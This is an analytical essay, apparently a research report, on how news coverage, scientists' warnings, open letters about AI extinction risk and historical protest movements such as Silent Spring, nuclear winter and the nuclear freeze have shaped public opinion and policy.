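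The stories had a large effect on readers' factual beliefs. Of those who saw the true story about crime, 68.5% answered correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. The difference, 33.3 percentage points, is the effect of publishing the true story instead of the false one. The table gives this effect for all four subjects.

| Subject | Ordinary news (percentage points) | Sponsored content (percentage points) |
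|---|---|---|
| Crime | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Unemployment | 24.4 | 16.3 |
| Renewable energy | 29.6 | 16.6 |
| Gender pay gap | 23.3 | 11.4 |

The crime figures come from the paper's main text and the others from its appendix. The main text and appendix give different figures for how many readers answered correctly on crime, but their estimates of the effect differ by only about a point.

Sponsored content had between 50% and about 70% of the effect of ordinary news, even though nobody had heard of the sponsor. A company can therefore get much of a newspaper's influence over factual beliefs about its technology by buying space in the paper.

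Attitudes and policy preferences hardly moved in the experiments. The largest difference across 16 comparisons was 4.7 points, in support for renewable energy tax credits. It was the only difference more than two standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 comparisons.

This is good evidence that one story rarely changes a policy preference immediately. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because readers saw only the front page and answered questions straight away. Some of the policy questions were also only loosely connected to the stories. Anand and colleagues asked about allowing facial recognition in public places, but a reader can learn that crime has risen and still see no reason to allow it.

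### Talk without persuasion

In the 2017 experiments, Twitter posts in each policy area shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the position taken in the articles. This need not contradict the German experiments, which found no change in opinion, because the balance of posts can change without anyone changing their mind.

Suppose people normally write 1,000 posts about a policy, 500 for it and 500 against. An article in favour prompts another 100 posts, 75 from people who already supported the policy and 25 from people who already opposed it. Supporters now write 575 of the 1,100 posts, or 52.3%, so expressed opinion has shifted by 2.3 points.

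King and colleagues measured how much the country talked about a subject, while Anand and colleagues measured what individual readers knew and wanted. Only Iyengar and colleagues measured how much an issue mattered to people. Together, the experiments suggest that journalists can affect what people talk about, what they believe about the facts and which problems they consider important, but that journalists have much less power over which policies people want, at least in the short term.

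This limit may not matter much for those who want AI regulated, because most Americans already agree with them. The issue lacks salience, and news coverage is better at raising salience than at changing opinions.

### What AI and biotechnology news contains

Journalists can cover a technology more without covering its dangers more. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field began by studying how prominent an issue is and later expanded to include which aspects of the issue journalists stress, which brings it close to the study of framing. A reader who sees daily news stories presenting AI as a business success may think about AI often without wanting a new law.

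Companies have strongly influenced both the amount of AI news and its content. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of the British AI articles it examined were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources journalists cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 increased media attention to AI tenfold. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund measured this in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before the release and the six months after. Journalists also wrote more about experts and political leaders after the release, and associated AI more closely with danger. OpenAI chose when to release ChatGPT but could not keep the coverage favourable.

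Xian and colleagues, in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), studied 24,827 articles from 2018 to 2023 and found that their tone was mostly neutral to positive. Articles about business were the most positive, while those about regulation and security tended to be neutral or negative. Coverage increased around major AI developments and also around policy discussions, so some of it was a response to what officials were already doing rather than public pressure that led them to act.

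News coverage of biotechnology was also mostly positive for many years. Nisbet and Lewenstein, in *Biotechnology and the American Media* (2002), studied the New York Times and Newsweek from 1970 to 1999 and found that most of the coverage stressed scientific progress and economic promise.

These studies describe what journalists published, not how readers responded. They also use different outlets, periods and search terms, so differences between them do not show that coverage changed.

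### When reporting prompts an inquiry

Investigative reporters can influence government more directly by giving officials new information. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them. The day after the report appeared, Senator Josh Hawley cited it when he announced an investigation and demanded records from Meta.

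There is good evidence that the report prompted Hawley's investigation. It came first, and he gave it as his reason. He could hardly have asked about an internal document he didn't know existed, although he was already a critic of Meta and might have investigated its chatbots eventually.

This case is a less clear example of the public route. One day was too short for the public to become concerned, for pollsters to measure that concern and for Hawley to respond to it. He may have expected voters to be angry, or he may have been angry himself. Either way, the issue's public salience could not have risen before the report reached an official with the power to act.

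The report's influence on later action is harder to establish. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. By then, parents had sued chatbot makers over the deaths of their children, so the commission had other reasons to act. The senator's investigation and the commission's orders only requested information and set no new rules for chatbots.

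### The missing link to law

No study has followed the same articles about AI or biotechnology through public discussion and lawmakers' attention to a vote on a law. The 2017 experiments cover the step from articles to discussion on Twitter, but they dealt with other subjects. Schiff's study covers the step from social media to Congress, with evidence only about timing.

The closest evidence comes from research on ordinary politics. Anand and colleagues cite several studies that link good news media to more responsive government. In one, *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), Snyder and Strömberg compared congressional districts that matched the areas served by local newspapers with those that did not. Where the match was poor, newspapers gave the local member of Congress less coverage, for reasons largely unrelated to the member's behaviour. Those members appeared as witnesses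 at fewer hearings, and their districts received less federal money. Coverage therefore seems to affect how hard politicians work for local voters, who can see the benefits and reward them at the next election. Voters have far less chance to notice whether a member of Congress has reduced the risk of an AI or biological disaster.

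## What scientists, writers and open letters add

Journalists mostly report dangers that someone else has already identified. When a technology's worst effects lie in the future, no victim can come forward, so the first warning usually comes from a scientist or a writer. That person can start the public route by alarming millions of readers, or take something closer to the elite-led route by persuading one president.

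### A name, credibility and permission to speak

Scientists and writers name problems. After 1983, a senator could ask about "nuclear winter" instead of asking whether smoke from burning cities would block out the sun, and an editor could fit the question into a headline.

Scientists and writers also bring credibility. Most voters and legislators cannot check a climate model or a claim about an AI system, so they judge the person giving the warning by past achievements and by whether that person gains from it.

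A warning can also give other people permission to speak, though this effect is harder to observe. Many researchers may share a worry but keep quiet in case their colleagues think them foolish. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how small differences in people's willingness to act before others do can greatly change how many end up acting. Suppose one of five researchers will speak out alone, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on. All five end up speaking. But if the researcher who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, only the first speaks, even though the group's private opinions have hardly changed.

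A joint letter removes this obstacle because all the names appear on the same day. In 1974, biologists used one to call for the halt in gene-splicing experiments that preceded the Asilomar conference. In 2024, biologists published a joint article warning against "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

### Silent Spring

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and bestselling nature writer, published *Silent Spring* in September 1962. She argued that farmers and government agencies were spraying DDT and other pesticides with little idea of the harm to wildlife and people. She wanted them to spray far less, although her critics often claimed she wanted to abolish pesticides.

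President Kennedy responded before the book was published. The New Yorker began printing excerpts on 16 June, and according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*, they disturbed him enough that he asked his science advisers to investigate. On 29 August a reporter mentioned public concern about pesticides and asked whether he had told government departments to look more closely. Kennedy said they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book".

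Television then brought the book a much larger audience. CBS broadcast a documentary about it on 3 April 1963 to an estimated ten to fifteen million people, and Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings the next day. Kennedy's advisers published their report on 15 May, the hearings opened on 16 May, and Carson testified on 4 June. The chemical industry's witnesses followed, but they got only a few inches of coverage on the inside pages of a few newspapers, according to *The Pest-Ridden Spring* (1963), a report in Time magazine.

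In *Use of Pesticides* (1963), the President's Science Advisory Committee insisted that the country must keep using pesticides, but set the goal of eliminating persistent toxic ones. The advisers also wrote that people had been "generally unaware" of the toxicity of pesticides until Carson's book. They based this on published writing and their own experience, not a survey. Still, they were scientists writing at the time, with no obvious reason to flatter her.

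The same report shows how much officials had already prepared. If the Department of Agriculture refused to register a pesticide, the manufacturer could demand registration "under protest" and sell it anyway, with nothing on the label to warn the buyer. The department considered this an evasion of the law and had recommended that every label carry a registration number. Congress abolished protest registration in 1964. In Kingdon's terms, specialists already had a solution in the policy stream when Carson drew attention to the problem.

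Larger changes took longer and had more causes. President Nixon's administration set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, after an oil-well blowout off Santa Barbara, a fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Cleveland and the first Earth Day. The agency stopped licensing DDT in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who made that decision, recalled in 2013 that DDT had attracted so much public attention because Carson featured it. Although he was recalling events from four decades earlier, his account suggests that she influenced which chemical the public wanted the agency to deal with.

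Many historians credit Carson with launching the American environmental movement single-handedly, according to the New-York Historical Society, but the historian Chad Montrie argues that the movement began well before 1962 (Webster, 2018, *Prof. Chad Montrie Challenges “The Myth of Silent Spring” in New Book*). A book review excerpted on the history website Bunk similarly criticizes histories that focus on famous individuals and leave out the activists who pushed presidents to act.

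The order of events supports Montrie on pollution in general. *Pollution, Political Agendas, and Policy Windows* (1996) traces how air and water pollution became national issues during the 1950s. Residents of Long Island went to court over pesticide spraying in 1958, and the government halted cranberry sales in 1959 after finding a weedkiller in the crop. Without Carson, Congress would probably still have dealt with pollution, but it is much less likely that a president would have ordered a review of pesticides in the summer of 1962.

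### Nuclear winter

The astronomer Carl Sagan was already a television celebrity when he began warning about the climatic effects of nuclear war. He was one of five scientists, led by Richard Turco, who used computer models to estimate how much sunlight the smoke from burning cities would block. They concluded that a large nuclear war could leave much of the land dark and below freezing for weeks or months.

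Sagan first described the result to the public on 30 October 1983 in Parade, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers across the United States. A conference on the subject opened in Washington the next day. On 20 November, ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Sagan explained nuclear winter in the televised discussion that followed. The journal Science did not publish the paper until 23 December, and some scientists criticised him for campaigning before their colleagues could examine the calculations.

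Congress held hearings in 1984 and required the Defense Department to report on the subject. In March 1985 the department accepted that the effect might be real but treated it as a further reason for existing policy, including nuclear deterrence and research into missile defence. Sagan had put a new problem on the policy agenda, but officials responded with their own solution rather than the deep cuts he wanted in both superpowers' arsenals.

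The science also became less favourable to Sagan. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a more detailed model, argued that the cooling after a nuclear war would be much milder, more like autumn than winter. Sagan lost more credibility in 1991 after warning that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across South Asia, which it did not. Researchers using modern climate models have since revived the prediction of severe cooling, but too late to help the 1980s campaign.

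The best evidence that nuclear winter changed policy comes from the Soviet side. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the work of Soviet and American scientists on it had been a great stimulus to him and others to act. In 1987 he and President Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their countries' intermediate-range missiles. But Gorbachev was looking back after more than a decade, and he had other reasons to want arms control, including a weak economy. Nuclear winter also did not create the American peace movement, which had already filled Central Park in June 1982. If Gorbachev's account is right, the idea influenced policy mainly through scientists who reached a leader who faced no competitive election, which makes it a better example of the elite-led route than of public pressure.

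### Warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large technological risks, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, and it eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. No major AI company adopted the pause.

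In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no request for a law or a pause, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about both to sign.

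Later campaigners asked for much more. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argued that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with present methods would cause human extinction, and called for an international halt. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served Presidents Obama and Biden.

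Employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Employees have credibility that professors lack, since they may see new systems before outsiders do and may risk their careers by speaking. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally.

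Researchers cannot clearly separate any effect of these warnings on public opinion from the effects of other events. Ryazanov and colleagues found that journalists associated AI more closely with danger in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but the pause letter came out in the fourth of those months, so researchers cannot tell how much of the change the letter caused. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share of Americans who feared losing control of AI was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025, although the book, the superintelligence statement, the employees' letter and Amodei's essay all appeared between the two surveys.

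One reason may be that many people already agreed. In September 2023, two years before the superintelligence statement, YouGov polled 1,118 Americans. Vox reported that 63% of voters thought regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, and 67% wanted limits on how powerful AI models could become even if American companies fell behind China. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, paid for the poll, and respondents may not hold firm views about a technology that does not exist.

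The warnings seem to have had more effect on people in power. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the question of whether AI threatens humanity's existence had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of the British government's AI summit in November 2023. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) dates the industry-wide discussion about the speed of AI development to the autumn, when Amodei published his essay. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, told the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say nobody can control the technology. He was using the experts' credibility to support his proposal. The timing does not prove that the letters persuaded him or anyone else in government, since AI systems were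 also becoming more capable and causing incidents.

### How far an argument can persuade

Newspaper opinion pieces, or op-eds, are easier to test than books and open letters because people can read one in a few minutes. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned 3,567 people, recruited online, to read one of five published op-eds or none. All five defended libertarian positions, for example that the United States should adopt a flat tax or that Wall Street banks do useful work.

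Reading an op-ed moved people towards the writer's position by between 0.43 points (on climate change) and 0.92 points (on Wall Street) on a seven-point scale. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it had hardly shrunk further after 30 days. The researchers suggest that some of the effect fades because the op-ed brings an argument to mind only temporarily, while some lasts because readers also learn new information. A common summary, that op-eds shift opinion by half a point for at least a month, therefore gives the size of the immediate effect but the duration of the smaller effect that remained.

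Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 2,200 journalists, congressional staff, academics, financiers and other professionals. Their views moved by 0.41 to 0.79 points on three subjects and hardly at all on the fourth, veterans' health care. An essay can therefore work through the elite-led route even if few ordinary voters read it, much as the New Yorker excerpts reached Kennedy.

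These effects are much larger than those Anand and colleagues found for single news stories in Germany, probably because the op-ed writers argued openly for a position, readers usually spent two to four minutes on the text, and the survey questions were about that position.

Even a persuasive op-ed changes national opinion very little, because few people read it. Coppock and colleagues estimate that a very successful one reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. The effect may be smaller outside an experiment, since people skip articles they expect to dislike. The researchers estimate that changing one reader's mind costs between 50 cents and 3 dollars, but they base that on the immediate effect, and a lasting change would cost roughly twice as much. The Cato Institute paid the participants and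 employed two of the researchers, and its scholars wrote most of the op-eds. It had agreed to let the team publish whatever it found.

### Following trusted leaders

Most people learn about a policy from politicians and commentators they already trust, and never read the original argument. Political scientists call the signals these figures send *elite cues*. John Zaller gave the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people rarely have a fully formed opinion about a policy. They answer pollsters based on whichever considerations come to mind, most of which they have taken from leaders on their own side.

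According to this account, if leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely should move furthest towards the shared position. If the leaders disagree, those people should move apart, because they know best which side they are supposed to be on.

Gabriel Lenz tested whether voters choose politicians for their views or adopt the views of politicians they already support, using surveys that interviewed the same people several times during election campaigns. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), he found that voters who learned where a politician stood seldom switched to one closer to their own view. More often, they adopted the view of the politician they already supported. In an earlier study that Coppock and colleagues cite, Lenz and Jonathan Ladd looked at British newspapers that switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election. They compared these papers'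 readers with other people and found large effects on how the readers voted.

Lenz's findings are a problem for the public route because, if voters take their positions from politicians, a poll showing support for a law may reflect what politicians have already decided. Public opinion could not then be the original cause of the law. In the op-ed experiments, however, Democrats also moved towards libertarian arguments, by an average of 0.58 points compared with 0.88 for Republicans. People can therefore respond to an argument from the other side when they read it, though in politics they seldom have occasion to read one.

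The cues on AI were still mixed at the end of 2026. The Associated Press reports that Trump objected to anything that might hinder the industry, while most Democrats wanted new rules and some Republicans had joined them in proposing ways to slow development. If the parties divide more clearly, Zaller's account suggests that support for regulation could fall among the Republicans who follow politics most closely. Bannon and Rice both signed the superintelligence statement, which gave supporters of both parties a reason to think a ban was compatible with their politics.

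### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think these warnings draw attention to the wrong problem. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" when AI already poses risks such as biased decisions, false information and fake pornographic images. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and similarly warned that they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

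The objection depends on several causal claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates. One is that talk of extinction feeds excitement about AI and so attracts investment, which then draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract money, that would not mean anyone had stopped working on present harms.

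Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on individual readers. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

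The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the study's many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher.

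These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about salience, because participants could rate both risks highly, while a legislative committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

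In October 2026, far fewer Americans saw a high risk of extinction than of job losses, so extinction is not the public's main concern. If warnings about extinction have distracted anyone, it is more likely to be officials and funders. To test this, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and hearings before and after the warnings.

### Warnings from company heads

Executives who warn about their own products attract attention because they appear to speak against their own interests. In 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that the companies are admitting to a good chance of ending human life if they succeed, and compared this to Russian roulette. Without those admissions, he would have to rely on his own arguments to persuade people of the danger.

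Critics reply that such warnings can be profitable. A system that might end civilisation sounds powerful, which may impress investors. Established companies can also afford safety rules that would bankrupt a smaller rival, and a pause can help companies that are behind. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The timing looks self-interested, but one would also expect it from someone who thought the existing companies were careless and that he could do better.

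*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds little support for another suspicion, that executives talk about distant catastrophe to distract from the harm they are causing now. Companies' recent public communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, and OpenAI's agreements seem to have restricted discussion of every kind of harm, including extinction.

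The motives of executives who warn about AI matter more to which remedy gets adopted than to whether the danger is real. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology executives cannot be trusted to do that and that Congress must pass laws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocacy group, wants compulsory audits for every company developing the most advanced models. Executives who have warned of catastrophe will have to decide whether to support such a law. A company that backed rules against its own commercial interests would give outsiders a better reason to believe its warnings.

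## What protests and campaigns change

Most people who worry about a technology have no scientific reputation and no access to a president, but they can march, sign petitions or refuse to buy a product. A movement may change news coverage, public opinion, votes or policy, but changing one does not guarantee changing the others. A march can get wide news coverage without changing anyone's mind. It can change an election result without changing opinion, by getting people who already agreed with the marchers to vote. A government may give in to a campaign that most voters dislike.

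All four effects are hard to measure because protest and political change often share a cause. If a county becomes more conservative, more of its residents will attend conservative rallies and more will vote Republican, even if the rallies persuade nobody. The best studies therefore use something, such as the weather, that changed the size of protests but had no other connection with politics.

### Civil rights protests and white voters

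The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, he collected about 275,000 front-page headlines and found that nonviolent protests predicted headlines about civil rights, while violent protests predicted headlines about riots. Organisers often scheduled marches for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening broadcast.

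Reporters' choice of words depended more on what protesters did than on what the police did. Reporters wrote mainly about rights when marchers were peaceful, even if the police attacked them, and about disorder when only the protesters were violent.

The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. By August 1967, 41% named crime, riots and similar threats to order. Protests also helped predict what members of Congress would talk about the next day. Congress in turn affected coverage of civil rights, which rose when it was considering a bill.

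To measure the effect on votes, Wasow compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election with counties farther away. He chose that distance because local newspapers and television stations would probably cover a protest that close. He followed the same counties over several elections, which removes the influence of lasting differences between them. He also looked separately at counties that were at least 90% white, where the total vote is a good guide to how white people voted.

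In those counties, a nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while a nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, estimates of the shift away from the Democrats after violence range from 1.5 to 7.9 points across all of Wasow's methods.

Distance from a protest is not random, however, because activists chose where to march and may have chosen places where white opinion was already changing. Wasow therefore also used differences in rainfall in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, when 137 protests turned violent and rain kept people indoors in some cities but not others. By this method, violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points, while a direct comparison of counties for the same month gave a drop of only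 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall method may have corrected a bias in the direct comparison or introduced a new one.

Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. That percentage is less certain than it sounds, because the simulations assumed, with little allowance for error, that the violence lowered Humphrey's vote share by about two points in the affected counties. They also assumed that the campaign would otherwise have gone the same way if King had lived.

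Ryan Enos, a political scientist at Harvard, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the findings may not apply to protests today, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive.

### Rain on the Tea Party's first rallies

The Tea Party was a conservative movement that grew out of anger at the American government's response to the 2008 financial crisis. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its first nationwide rallies on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared counties where it rained that day with counties where it stayed dry. The study adjusted for how often it normally rained in each county in April, to avoid simply comparing wet regions with dry ones. The two groups had voted much the same way in earlier elections.

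Rain roughly halved attendance at the rallies, a drop equal to 0.082% of a county's population. The results imply that rain also lowered the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections by about 1.56 percentage points. Dividing 1.56 by 0.082 gives 19, so an extra 0.1% of the population at a rally meant an estimated 1.9 extra points for the Republicans.

In a hypothetical county of 100,000 people, 0.1% is 100 protesters. If 40,000 people vote, 1.9 points is 760 votes, or seven to eight for each extra protester. The rally alone could not plausibly have had that effect, but people who met there went on to form local groups. In 2010, counties where the 2009 rallies had been dry had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers than counties where it had rained. Good weather in 2009 also roughly doubled attendance at the next year's rallies and was followed by higher donations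 to a Tea Party fund.

The rallies also affected news coverage and policy. Local newspapers in areas where it rained published about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20–25%. Members of Congress from districts where it stayed dry voted more conservatively afterwards, and Democrats in those districts were more likely to retire.

Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked mainly by bringing people together. Another theory of protest is that large crowds influence politicians by revealing how many voters are angry. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because politicians can't learn how angry voters are from rain on one day. The researchers' own explanation suggests that, for a campaign about AI or biotechnology, what participants do in the following year may matter more than the size of the crowd.

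### What rain cannot show

Both studies assume that rain affected votes only through the protests. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* lists 194 ways that assumption could fail in studies of this kind, drawn from the many other things researchers have used weather to explain. A wet day in April 2009 seems unlikely to have changed votes 18 months later for reasons unrelated to the rallies. But Madestam and colleagues accept that rain may also have made the rallies less inspiring for those who came, or kept reporters away. In that case, the results would still show that the rallies mattered, but the estimated effect of each extra protester would be too high.

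Neighbouring counties also get rain at the same time, so a sample of 2,758 counties may contain only a few independent weather systems. If politics was shifting region by region at the same time, a storm could coincide with the shift by chance. *Spurious Weather Effects* reports simulations in which standard statistical tests found a nonexistent effect up to 99% of the time.

Madestam and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008. None produced a combined effect as large as the actual protest date did. Wasow similarly tested rain just before King's death and rain later that April, and neither predicted votes. Because he tested only two other periods, the Tea Party result is more secure.

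Neither study can measure an effect that reached the whole country equally. If a televised march moved voters in Alabama and Oregon by the same amount, a comparison of nearby and distant counties would show no effect.

### Fourteen waves of protest, and the bias towards success

Civil rights and the Tea Party are among the most successful American movements of the past century, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary campaign is likely to achieve. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) used a database of nearly all protests in the United States between 2017 and 2022. They identified 14 waves of protest, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the environment, and tracked internet activity, opinion, votes and policy before and after each wave began.

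The protest waves produced a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on anything else. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), Gethin and Pons report that online attention returned to normal within two weeks. Only the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020 had larger effects. They increased support for the Democrats and led legislators to do more on racial issues, although some of the results changed with the statistical method.

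Size does not explain the exception, since the 2017 Women's March drew more people, over four million, and had no consistent effect on attitudes. Gethin and Pons suggest that the exceptional national coverage of the Floyd protests may explain it, or that protests that break rules have more effect than orderly ones. Even for the Floyd protests, the result depends on when researchers measure opinion. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short term conservative backlash* describes research in which opinion first moved against the protesters and then, by November, towards them.

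These findings are the best available guide to what a typical protest achieves within a few months, but they are less informative about slower effects, such as the local organising that followed the Tea Party rallies. All 14 waves also supported liberal causes at a time when most Americans had already taken sides, whereas views on AI did not yet follow party lines.

Researchers study famous movements partly because those movements leave more evidence. Successful movements have archives, memoirs and anniversaries, while a group that dissolved after four meetings may leave only an abandoned website. If 100 campaigns begin and five succeed, a historian who studies the five successes and the five best-known failures will find a success rate of 50%, when the true rate is 5%.

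More careful research has the same bias toward movements that grew large. *Do Protests Work?* reviews natural experiments and lists ones on civil rights, the Tea Party, Black Lives Matter and the Women's March. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared large campaigns around the world and found that about 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. A new group with 30 members cannot treat 53% as its own chance of success, because most such groups never become large enough for researchers to count.

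### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is the closest American precedent for a mass movement to halt a dangerous technology. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, drafted the proposal in 1980, and that November voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved it. In 1982, more than 100 Vermont town meetings endorsed it, and later that year so did voters in nine of the ten states that held a ballot on it. Petitions gathered several million signatures.

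The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. After the Democrats gained seats in that year's elections, the House passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. It did not bind the president, and an amendment allowed the freeze to lapse if the United States and the Soviet Union did not then reduce their weapons. Later that month the House also voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate never passed the resolution.

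President Reagan first suggested that the Soviet Union was manipulating the protesters, but later told them, "I'm with you." In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained a heated issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Because he said this in private, it is better evidence than a speech that he was aware of the pressure.

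The arms treaties that followed have several rival explanations. Reagan had offered in November 1981 to give up intermediate-range missiles, before the freeze became a national campaign but after enormous protests in Western Europe. He had also long disliked nuclear weapons. The Soviet negotiators walked out in late 1983, when the movement was near its peak, and the two sides reached agreement only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Reagan's supporters credit his military build-up, which they believe the Soviet economy could not match.

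Most Americans told pollsters they supported a nuclear freeze, but for many of them the issue wasn't important enough to decide their vote. In the 1984 presidential election, the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states.

There is strong evidence that the campaign put the freeze on Congress's agenda, since few members had any reason to debate it before the local votes. There is reasonable evidence that it influenced Reagan's tone and his interest in talks. The link to the 1987 treaty is much weaker because so much else had changed by then, especially the Soviet leadership.

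### One analyst's estimates for other technologies

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests, estimated for each of several technologies how much protest had raised the probability that a government or institution would restrict it. He counted open letters and public advocacy as protest, as well as demonstrations.

| Outcome | Estimated increase in probability (percentage points) |
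|---|---|
| Cancellation of Harvard's SCoPEx experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment of the same kind | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Later nuclear treaties | 5–15 |
| Tighter British emissions policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
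| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs (chemicals that destroy ozone) in the 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| European freeze on modified crops | 30–50 |

The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups wrote an open letter against a SCoPEx test flight. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison considered the letter the likely cause because of the timing. He gave protest less credit in the case of SPICE, whose lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

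These figures are Harrison's own judgement after two to four hours of reading on each case, and he warned that he might have missed important history. He was looking for cases where protest might have worked, so the table cannot show how often protest fails.

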